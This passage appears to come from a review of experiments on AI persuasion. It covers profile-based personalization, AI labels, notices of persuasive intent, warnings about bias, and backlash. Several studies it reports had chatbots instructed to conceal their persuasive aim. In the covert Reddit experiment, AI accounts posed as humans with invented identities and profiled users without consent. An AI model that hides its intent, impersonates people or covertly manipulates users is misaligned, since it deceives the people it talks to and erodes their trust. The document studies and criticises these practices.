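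The effect of personalization probably depends on the topic too. Personality is a fair guide to whether someone would enjoy a weekend in Rome more for meeting people or for seeing ancient buildings. Whether a country should impose sanctions depends more on the likely consequences, which are the same whatever the reader's personality. In the debates, GPT-4 with a profile no longer had a significant advantage over humans on the most heated topics, although the smaller samples make that hard to interpret.

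The effect of the format is harder to judge. Hackenburg and Margetts expected that personalization might help more in a conversation than in a single message, but it added less than half a point in the British conversations. The estimate from the debates may be so much larger partly because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. An AI with so little room has to choose its best argument, and a profile might help it choose, whereas an AI that writes several long replies can cover most arguments anyway. The tailored and untailored texts had similar styles, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised. Nobody has tested whether length explains the difference by varying it.

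Researchers have also used different kinds of data, from initial preferences to demographics. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which reviews these studies, suggests that this variation may explain their conflicting findings. Some researchers argue that personality traits or moral values would work better than demographics. Studies of personality have produced more positive results, but mostly on ratings of advertisements. An experiment would help settle this by giving one AI a personality profile, another a demographic profile and a third no profile, then measuring participants' opinions on the same policies.

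### People who notice the targeting

None of these studies found that people who noticed the targeting resisted more. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers either hid the targeting or announced it, and did not track people who noticed it on their own.

In one of their studies, Matz and colleagues divided 471 people into three groups. One group learned nothing about the source of the advertisements, another learned that an AI had written them, and a third also learned that the AI had tailored them to different personalities. People in all three groups showed a similar preference for advertisements that matched their personality. But they compared the advertisements in pairs, so a loss of trust in both would not have shown up.

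The warning was more direct in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025). In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, participants read real British political advertisements from Facebook that a language model had scored for how well they suited people who are open to new experiences. Each person saw five advertisements that did not match their personality and ten that did. A pop-up appeared over five of the matched advertisements, and in the later studies it warned that the text seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". Participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive than the others, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the ratings.

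Hackenburg and Margetts, by contrast, told GPT-4 to hide the targeting and that it was an AI. They cite earlier research in which people thought less of a message once they realised it was targeted or written by an AI, which suggests that people discount such messages. In their own experiment, readers of correctly targeted messages were 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written them.

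These results make a strong reaction to a labelled advertisement unlikely. They are a poor guide to how the shopkeeper would feel if she realised halfway through a conversation that the chatbot knew how she voted, because an advertisement is easy to ignore and people already expect advertisers to target them. The studies with warnings also measured how persuasive the advertisements seemed, not irritation or changes in political opinion.

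### When two advocates argue before one listener

We can only infer how personalization would affect paired AI advocacy, because each of these experiments had only one persuader trying to persuade the participant. The closest case is the debates between two humans in which only one had the other's data, but the listener in those debates was also the opponent.

If both advocates had the same accurate profile, each might gain about 0.43 points, the British average. If their effects add up, the two gains would cancel, and the listener would end where she would have without personalization. But a profile may help one side more than the other. If the listener cannot drive, knowing this helps only the advocate for a car-free street. If she owns a shop, both advocates can use that fact, one to argue about passing trade and the other about deliveries.

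If only one advocate held the profile, the British results suggest an average advantage of less than half a point. An instruction to use more facts had about five times that effect. The debate results are consistent with a larger advantage, particularly when the advocates must be brief. An inaccurate profile could be worse than none, since the wrongly targeted political messages had only half the effect of the untargeted ones. A listener who found out that only one side had her data would also have a reason to distrust that side, but no study has tested how she would react.

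Unequal access to the listener's reasons could matter more. After the Trump and Kirk shootings, debunking dialogues lowered belief far more than a fixed list of facts did, though this comparison was also between a conversation and a short text. Two advocates who read the same conversation would both know the listener's reasons, but they might not benefit equally. People mostly give reasons for what they already believe, so an advocate who disagrees with the listener has specific objections to answer, while one who agrees can only support points the listener has already made. The debunking dialogues tested only advocates who disagreed, so they cannot show how much an advocate who agreed would gain.

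## Experiments on telling people about the AI and its purpose

In many of the experiments described so far, participants did not know that the AI was trying to persuade them. Lin and colleagues introduced their campaigning chatbots as neutral, and the most effective instruction in the British experiments included an order to hide the aim of persuading. Advocates in a debate cannot hide that aim. If people resist an AI once they know its purpose, these experiments may have found little backlash only because participants did not know it.

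Source disclosure means telling people that the messages come from an AI, while intent disclosure means telling them that the AI is trying to change their minds. Someone can know they are talking to an AI without suspecting that it has been instructed to persuade them. Older theories of persuasion suggest that disclosing intent should matter more. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that attempts at persuasion can provoke resistance, and Marian Friestad and Peter Wright added in 1994 that people respond differently once they recognise a persuasion tactic.

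### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

The simplest test is to label a written message as AI-generated. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), messages about public policy were as persuasive with the label as without it. The result could be different in a conversation, where people have longer to react to the speaker.

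In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with 506 people who believed a conspiracy theory and 449 who held some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They randomly assigned participants to be told that they were talking to an AI or to an "expert", and varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human style. After two rounds of conversation, belief in conspiracy theories had fallen by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5. Neither the description of the speaker nor the style made a significant difference.

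The word "expert" was ambiguous. In comments at the end, 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly took the expert for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. In the expert group, 47.5% of people abandoned the survey, compared with 42.7% in the AI group. The researchers still found no difference between the groups when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

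Ballot and colleagues expected people to give way more easily to a machine, because they thought nobody worries about losing face in front of one, but they found the opposite. In their experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 discussed it with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The model had the same instructions in both cases, and there was also a control group. The experiment had 554 participants, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on AI and health.

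Belief fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. Belief fell by 5.9 points more among people who thought their partner was human than among those who knew it was an AI (interval 2.6 to 9.2). About 12% of people who knew their partner was an AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 18% of those who thought it was human and fewer than 1% of the control group.

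Ballot and colleagues also measured some of the feelings that make up reactance, which few experiments on AI persuasion have done. People in the AI-label group felt a somewhat greater threat to their freedom than people in the human-label group (d = 0.26) and saw their partner as less neutral (d = 0.52). The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued back. Belief in the theory still fell by almost 8 points in the AI-label group relative to the control group, so these reactions did not lead to a backfire.

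The size of the gap between the two labels is less certain. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which they could do only in the human-label group. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for gender. But people who doubt a cover story may also be harder to persuade. If so, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was.

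Health may also be a special case. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when a topic affects them personally, and that the public has become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. According to the review that gives their sample size, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. No single experiment on these labels has compared health with other topics.

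*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the largest test of a label in a live conversation. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to require providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI. In it, 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies and talked to an OpenAI model that argued for it. The researchers chose issues on which an AI had been persuasive in the earlier British experiments, and told participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

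One group saw no label, while another saw a card with the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner with the same information during it. Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. After adjusting for people's initial support, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from 2.0 points lower to 2.1 points higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 3.7 points as practically equivalent, so the result is evidence that the label made no practical difference, not just a failure to find one.

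Nearly everyone in the label group remembered the label, but it gave them no new information. About 98% of the people who saw no label also said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of them remembered a label that had not been there. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Ballot and colleagues, who compared people who knew about the AI with people who believed they were talking to a human. Believing that the speaker is human may make people easier to persuade, at least on health, but a label cannot remove that effect when people already know they are talking to an AI.

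AI labels change belief more when the origin of the content affects whether it is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, but the quality of an argument about rent control doesn't depend on who wrote it.

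### Knowing that the AI has a purpose

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card with more information. A highlighted box began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the chatbot would defend. Below it were the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order not to reveal its aim, and a note that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. The chatbot had no information about which card each participant had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments to the card.

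Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group. After adjustment, the rise was 6.8 points smaller than in the group without a label (interval 4.4 to 9.2), so the notice removed about half of the effect. Afterwards, 79% of the group remembered the notice. In an exploratory analysis, the notice removed an estimated 8.6 points among the people who took it in.

The estimated effect of the notice was negative on all 60 issues. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because there were only about 25 participants per issue and the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average. Comparing two halves of the issues is simpler and more informative. The notice removed 7.6 points on the half where the researchers expected the chatbot to be most persuasive, and 6.2 points on the other half.

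The people who saw the notice became more critical but hardly angrier. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they argued back more in their heads, by their own report (0.49 higher on a seven-point scale), and found the conversation more manipulative (0.62 higher). They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100. About 15.5% of them wrote an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced" in the chat, twice the share in the other groups. Their anger was only 0.13 higher than in the label-only group, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.15 higher than in the group without a label, which would pass the usual significance test. Average anger stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group.

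The notice also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for organisations that use them. Such distrust would count as backlash if it lasted, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured it only once, straight after the conversation.

A general warning about language models can have an effect even if it does not describe the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which had not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 American participants. Some of them first read a short warning that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a model that tried to change their political views. One experiment covered housing policy, and the other used 15 questions on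 matters such as gun purchases, immigration and the death penalty, with each participant discussing one.

The warning reduced movement towards the AI's position by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. This extra information made no detectable difference. The reduction was 3.5 points with it and 3.2 points with the general warning alone. General trust in AI did not fall significantly after the warning.

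The 48% figure is an average of the percentage reductions across topics. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning reduced belief change by 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. The two averages weight the topics differently, so the exact share is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

### A warning that the AI favours the other party

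DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people believe that the AI favours the opposing party. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of such a belief over three rounds of conversation.

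Before the conversation, Democrats in one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned right, while Republicans in that group read that it leaned left. A second group read the same warning along with true details about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. A third group read only that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and a control group read nothing.

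Agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, by 0.93 after the simple party warning, and by 0.86 after the version with Altman. The warnings reduced the effect by 23% and 28%, respectively. The general remark about bias had no detectable effect. This contrasts with Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which mentioned persuasion, manipulation and hidden motives. People may be more forgiving of an AI that makes mistakes than of one with an agenda, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

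DiGiuseppe and Robison also analysed what participants wrote. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, whereas people using the warning as an excuse to stop listening would be expected to write less or brush the arguments aside. If people were mainly defending their party, the warning should have had a larger effect on strong partisans and those who disliked the other party most, but the effect was not significantly larger in either group. Participants who read the warnings were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions and trusted chatbots slightly less.

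### Why announcing the aim hardly weakened the conspiracy dialogues

Costello and colleagues found a much smaller loss in *Just the Facts*. In one version of the debunking dialogue, 132 believers learned that the AI would "attempt to persuade you that the 'conspiracy theory' belief you hold is not true". Their belief fell by 9.1 points (interval 5.7 to 12.5), compared with 10.9 points in the baseline dialogue. Five of 137 dropped out after the conversation began, about the same share as in the baseline.

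The experiment may have been too small to reveal a loss. If the announcement had removed 28% of the effect, as the stronger party warning did, an experiment of this size would have detected the loss only about one time in three. It would have detected a loss of half about three times in four. The best estimate is that the effect shrank by 16%, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss of just over half. This was the only version containing evidence for which Costello and colleagues could not rule out a loss that large at the 95% level.

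The effect of disclosing the AI's purpose may also depend on the kind of belief. Suppose an adviser gives someone three good arguments for rent control. If she thinks he is neutral, she can assume that he looked at both sides and found the case for it stronger. If she learns that he had orders to argue for it, she can reasonably give the same arguments less weight, because he would have produced three arguments anyway and left out the ones against. A specific rebuttal of a conspiracy theory loses less force when people know its purpose. For example, the rod that held up the flag on the moon explains why the flag stood out, even if the person who mentions it wants to win the argument.

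Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. The economic experiment is evidence against a simple version of this idea, because warnings weakened the AI's influence even though the participants' beliefs were largely factual. But those beliefs were also tied to party politics, and the warnings were about party bias. A warning might weaken an argument about the moon landings less than it would weaken one about tax cuts.

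The wording of the notices also varied widely. The believers in the conspiracy experiment read one sentence about persuasion, on a page that still called the AI neutral. The British participants were told that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, and a banner reminded them of that purpose throughout the conversation. The American warnings mentioned manipulation or hostility to the reader's party. The loss tended to be larger when a notice gave more reason for suspicion, but no experiment has varied the wording enough to test this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that they cannot separate the effect of their chatbot's aim from that of its method or its instruction to conceal the aim.

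A small sample and mild wording together are enough to explain why Costello and colleagues detected no loss. Showing participants the detailed British notice before a debunking dialogue would test whether conspiracy beliefs are also less sensitive to disclosure.

### Why a smaller effect is not backfire

A notice causes discounting if it removes up to 100% of a message's effect, and backfire if it removes more. The table gives the estimated loss in each experiment and the largest loss within its interval.

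| Experiment | What people learned | Estimated loss | Largest loss in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim and instructions | 54% | 73% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade or manipulate | 48% | 60% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI leans towards the other party, with details about Altman | 28% | 40% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI leans towards the other party | 23% | 35% |
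| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to persuade them | 16% | About 55% |

The percentages in the top row are the adjusted reduction divided by the 12.6 points that people moved without a label. Even with the largest loss in the table, more than a quarter of the movement toward the AI's side would remain.

These percentages compare two groups that both talked to a persuasive AI, so some of the movement may be drift. The British experiment comes closest to ruling out backfire, although it had no group that skipped the conversation. Participants started at about 50 points on average, and the chatbot argued for its policy whatever they thought of it, so drift towards the middle of the scale should largely cancel out. For the notice to have caused backfire, people who had not talked to the chatbot about the policy would have had to become more than 6.3 points more favourable on their own.

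The evidence is weaker in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, where the AI usually argued against the participant's initial view, so drift towards the middle would look like persuasion. If drift made up half of the 8.4 points, a warning that halved the movement could have removed all of the real persuasion. That would be complete discounting, but the experiments cannot distinguish it from a slight backfire.

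Nyhan and Reifler suspected that arguing back causes backfire. Notices made people argue back more, both in their heads and in the chat, but on average people still moved towards the AI's position. Some individuals may have moved away, especially those who had opposed the policy from the start. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked whether the notice made these opponents especially angry or argumentative and found no clear sign of it, but they did not report the same check for changes in support.

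### What declared advocates should expect

In paired AI advocacy, the listener knows by design that each AI has a side to defend. If the one-sided results carry over, each advocate will move her less than it would with its aim hidden. On a policy question, an AI might move her by about 6 points instead of 12.6. On a conspiracy theory, the difference might be smaller, with her belief falling by 9 points instead of 11. Neither result suggests that an advocate will push her away from its own position.

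The loss may be smaller in a fair debate than in the British experiment. Declared advocates are not told to hide their aims, so the listener does not discover a deception. Calling the conspiracy dialogue a debate did not detectably weaken it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that people may react less to such notices as they get used to them.

The two advocates may lose different amounts of influence. A listener who thinks one favours the opposing party could discount it by about a further quarter and trust the other as before. She would then drift towards her own side, although neither advocate had caused backfire. This is an inference from the experiment with party warnings, which had no group that was told the AI leaned towards their own party. Using the same AI for both sides, without associating either advocate with a party, would remove one reason for unequal treatment.

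Participants in these experiments also had to talk with the AI. In the British study, they had to complete two rounds of conversation before moving on, and only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a card left before the chat began. Members of a paid survey panel have a reason to stay, but a voter who reads on her own phone that a chatbot has instructions to change her opinion can close the window before reading its arguments.

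## Surveys and observation outside the laboratory

Voters who close a campaign chatbot's window don't leave a rating. Paid participants can report what they believe after a conversation, but we can't tell from their answers how many other people would have refused to talk to the chatbot, or would still resent the organisation behind it a month later.

Counting the people who refuse to talk to a chatbot could turn a measured gain into a loss. In an invented example, a campaign's chatbot messages 1,000 opponents of the plan to close the high street. One hundred of them talk to it and end 6 points more favourable than similar opponents who got no message. The other 900 close the window in annoyance and end 1 point less favourable. Average support across all 1,000 falls by 0.3 points, which is backfire, but a study of only the 100 who stayed would report a gain of 6. None of the experiments above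 measured whether people who turn a chatbot away change their opinions.

### Visitors to debunkbot.com

When their 2024 paper came out, Costello and colleagues opened a website, debunkbot.com, where anyone could try the debunking dialogue without being paid. Costello gave the data to Justin Dollman, a reader of the paper, whose *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) covers the first four months, when the site drew more than 30,000 visitors. Among those whose ratings he could analyse, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain (figures are rounded).

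The 17% is not a measure of backfire. Everybody on the site talked to the debunking AI, so there is no control group, and noisy ratings can make a sizeable minority seem to harden even while everyone's actual belief is falling. The site also had its own sources of error:

- Dollman kept people who rated their theory below 50, whom the original experiments left out and who had more room to rise than to fall.
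- The slider started at 50. A visitor who set it to 30 before the conversation and clicked straight past it afterwards would appear to have gained 20 points of belief, and one who had set it to 90 would appear to have lost 40.
- Some visitors were probably joking. The site's name and its question "Will you change your mind?" struck Dollman as a slightly antagonistic invitation, one that lets people feel they win by not budging.

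The 17% figure could also understate hardening, because people who started at 100 could not report a rise. The most common pair of answers, given by 9% of people, was 100 before and 100 after. Still, if most visitors who finished had hardened noticeably, many more than 17% should have given a higher rating. The data therefore count against widespread hardening among those who finished, but provide little evidence about whether a minority hardened.

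Those who finished were also an unusual group. Among those who described themselves, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic and 11.5% were Republicans, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Most visitors never completed the conversation. Many had presumably come out of curiosity after reading about the paper, so their leaving is weak evidence of irritation. Another 34% clicked a button refusing the use of their data. Dollman regrets their absence most, because researchers of conspiracy beliefs would most like to study people suspicious enough to refuse.

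### Judging a campaign before talking to it

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who tested AI labels and notices in Britain, have also asked what people think of a campaign chatbot before they meet one. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,800 people in the United Kingdom and 1,800 in the United States. Participants first named a political or social issue that mattered to them, and on average rated its importance above 6 out of 7. They then read one of four short, randomly assigned descriptions of a campaign on the opposing side getting in touch.

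The contact was a human campaigner in two descriptions and an AI chatbot in the other two. The contact either shared information and left the person to decide what to do with it, or tried to change the person's opinion with "persuasion techniques", adapting its arguments to what the person said. Nobody talked to a campaigner or a chatbot. The table shows how much each feature changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

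| Outcome | Persuasive instead of informational, US | Persuasive instead of informational, UK | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom to decide | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptable way to campaign | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
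| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Interest in taking part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The open attempt to persuade raised the sense of threat by about half a standard deviation, several times as much as the use of an AI did. Using an AI did more than persuasion to damage the organisation's reputation and to make people agree that this "is not how campaigns should operate". Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that people object to persuasion because it feels like pressure, and to AI because a machine seems the wrong sort of participant in politics.

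The researchers had predicted that objections to AI and to persuasion would reinforce each other, but this did not happen in either country. In Britain, using an AI made less difference on four of the six outcomes when the contact was already trying to persuade. A campaign that only wants to inform people may therefore lose more goodwill by using a chatbot than one that openly tries to persuade them, though people still judged the persuasive AI most harshly overall.

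Interest in taking part hardly changed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people were already so reluctant to talk to the other side that their interest had little room to fall. But average interest was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, which leaves some room, and the same participants said they would avoid campaigns that used these methods. Perhaps people disapprove of a practice in general but are still curious enough to try it once. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted more favourably to the AI, relative to the human, than others did, so some people who would refuse to talk to a canvasser might talk to a chatbot.

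The persuasion result is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary encounter. The persuasive descriptions differed from the informational ones in several ways, and mentioning "persuasion techniques" encourages suspicion just before the questions about pressure and manipulation. Every campaign also opposed the participant on an issue they cared about, where theories of reactance predict the strongest response. Participants were also judging a description of a campaign rather than a conversation they had taken part in. In the same researchers' British conversations, people who had read the chatbot's instructions also disapproved of the campaign's methods, but they were hardly angry and still moved towards its position.

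### Blunt and polite chatbots

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance after an actual exchange with a chatbot, though a short and partly scripted one. Their 158 American participants imagined themselves in situations such as deciding on dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each told a chatbot about a plan that went against good advice, in this case a fast-food meal, and GPT-4o answered in a sentence or two. It used one of three styles:

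- The direct chatbot told people what they should not do and what they should do instead.
- The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative.
- The third let its disapproval slip out, with an "um" or a hasty correction, and then made a milder suggestion.

Participants rated their anger at 2.45 out of 7 on average after the direct message and 1.73 after the polite one. Their ratings of threat to their freedom were 2.75 after the direct message and 2.00 after the polite one. The disapproving slips provoked about as much anger and sense of threat as the direct orders did. People also described, in their own words, how the message had affected their plan. In about 52% of the answers about the direct chatbot, people reported no effect, compared with 27% for the polite one. Only 11% said they would follow the direct advice, compared with 33% for the polite advice.

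Some participants wanted to defy the direct chatbot. One wrote that it made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". A belief rating would have counted this person as agreeing with the message.

Every group received advice, so the study cannot show that the direct messages made anyone more likely to stick to the bad plan. The plans were imaginary, and one researcher, who did not know which style each person had seen, sorted the answers. The direct chatbot gave orders without reasons, whereas the debunking dialogues offered hundreds of words of courteous evidence. The direct AI in Argyle and colleagues' study also gave reasons, which may explain why they found no advantage for a gentle interview over direct argument.

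Cox and colleagues report that many people found the polite chatbot bland, and several called it condescending or patronising. Dollman thought the debunking AI's friendly openings might also seem patronising to the people researchers most want to reach, though he was very unsure.

### Covert comments on Reddit

The largest test on people who had not signed up for research took place without their knowledge on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum from accounts that looked human.

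The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the models saw only the post. For the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. For the third, the researchers used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post appeared.

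Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, replies based on the post alone 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Human replies earned one about 3% of the time. The small difference between personalized replies and those based on the post alone fits the small effects of personalization in the survey experiments.

The comparison with humans is less secure. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of AI reply, but the human figure comes from whoever else chose to comment, including people who made little effort. They also dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478 of 1,061. Posts disappear for many reasons, but this would have excluded anyone who deleted a thread in annoyance. A delta records only a change of mind, so a reply that made the poster more stubborn counted the same as one the poster ignored, and the experiment could not have detected backfire.

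Some of the success may also have come from lies about who was speaking. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that became public. In 43% of them, the writer claimed a personal identity, such as having a particular occupation or having experienced trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which the language models did not have.

According to the draft, forum users never raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April in a post that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. The post lists some of the invented speakers, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission, and that people did not come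 to the forum to discuss their views with AI "or to be experimented upon". They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to oppose publication.

In the message the moderators quoted, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said they had checked every comment for harm and that the importance of the subject justified the study. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but called the risks minimal and said it had no power to block publication.

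Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers then said they would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the data (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

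The moderators' post drew about 1,500 comments, and trust was a recurring theme, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, who directs a research laboratory on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they did not. One reader of that article commented that they would become "unpersuadable" online if AI replies were common. Discounting on that scale would also reduce the influence of honest human speakers.

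This is the clearest case of backlash in the literature, but its cause is hard to identify. People learned all at once that the writers were machines, that the life stories were false, that a model had profiled them and that nobody had asked for their consent. An AI that disclosed its identity and purpose would give them fewer grounds for anger. It is also unclear whether the people who protested were the same people who had awarded deltas. None of these accounts reports how many posters returned to their old opinions, or whether people took part in the forum less afterwards.

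A much smaller trial, *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), used an openly declared AI. Its researchers set up a YouTube account whose description said that it was an AI agent that checked facts and started debates, and posted comments under videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a group of online communities centred on men's grievances. Some comments led to active debates and others got no response. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and went no further, a reaction that a paid survey would rarely record. The researchers think it very likely that the declaration put some users off, but this can't be tested because there was no comparison account that hid its nature.

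### Backlash that belief ratings miss

Belief ratings can detect backfire on the question under discussion, among people who stay to answer it, but they are a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to an AI about either a real petition or a neutral topic, and the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by more than 10 percentage points. However, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The two effects were uncorrelated across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one study and eight persuasion strategies in another, though so few comparisons could easily miss a modest relationship. Even so, a chatbot might leave people agreeing with it but less inclined to act.

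Ratings also miss avoidance, because people who avoid a chatbot never rate it. To measure avoidance, researchers could randomly assign who is invited to a conversation, rather than who has one, and later send everyone a survey that seems unrelated, including people who closed the window. Comparing the invited and uninvited groups would then capture the effect on people the chatbot annoyed as well as on those it persuaded.

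Resentment of the sender needs a different test, since people can accept an argument and still think worse of the organisation that made it. Participants in the legitimacy experiment answered direct questions about this, but only after imagining the contact. In a stronger design, the same organisation would write some weeks later, on another subject, both to people it had already contacted and to people who had never heard from it. If the first conversation had reduced people's trust in the organisation, the second message would persuade them less than it persuaded those hearing from it for the first time.

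Some of the loss on r/changemyview may have been among people who never read an AI comment and learned of the experiment from the moderators. Surveys of the people in a conversation can't measure that, because the control group would hear the same news. Researchers would have to compare whole forums that had discovered covert AI accounts with forums that had not, and track how often their members still changed their minds.

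## What one-sided results predict for two opposing advocates

In nearly all the experiments described so far, one persuader argued for one position, and people seldom moved away from it. These results don't show what happens when a second advocate argues the other side. Two opposing messages can push people's views further apart even if each message alone would move everyone toward the position it argues for.

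Suppose a supporter of closing the high street to cars rates the plan at 70 points and an opponent rates it at 30. Each hears one advocate for the closure and one against it. A message is *friendly* if it argues for the side the listener already favours and *opposing* if it argues for the other side, so the case for closure is friendly to the supporter and opposing to the opponent.

| Friendly message moves each person | Opposing message moves each person | Supporter ends at | Opponent ends at | Outcome |
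|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 points | 68 | 32 | Convergence |
| 3 points | 3 points | 70 | 30 | Cancellation |
| 4 points | 2 points | 72 | 28 | Polarization |

Nobody backfires in any row. In the last one, the opponent becomes 2 points more favourable on hearing the case for closure and 4 points less favourable on hearing the case against. If the effects of the two messages simply add up, the outcome depends on this sum:

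change in the gap = (friendly effect on supporters + friendly effect on opponents) − (opposing effect on supporters + opposing effect on opponents).

The sum has to include both groups because one advocate may have the better case. If a supporter starts at 70 and an opponent at 30, and the case for closure moves everyone up 6 points while the case against moves everyone down 2, they end at 74 and 34. The message the supporter agreed with moved her three times as far as the one she disagreed with, but the gap between the two people is still 40 points.

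### Parallel updating

Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*, from a series of randomized experiments, that information moves people on both sides of politics in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. If the amounts were exactly equal, two opposing advocates could shift the public's average view but not the gap between supporters and opponents.

A 2019 draft of the book describes a typical experiment in which some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax, and others read nothing. In a sample of roughly 1,000 online participants, Democrats and Republicans who read nothing differed by more than one step on a seven-step scale of support for the tax. In a separate sample of policy professionals, they differed by about two and a half steps. The article moved both parties towards supporting the tax by between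 half a step and a full step in both samples.

Coppock distinguishes a strong version of his thesis, in which information affects everyone identically, from a weak version, in which it never moves some people forwards and others backwards. He concedes that the strong version is easy to disprove, since effects often differ a little between groups, but says that a difference such as 3 points for one party and 5 for the other rarely matters politically. Such a difference could matter with two opposing advocates. If people on both sides moved 5 points in response to a message from their own side and 3 points in response to one from the other side, hearing one of each would widen the gap between them by 4 points. Every row of the table is compatible with the weak version.

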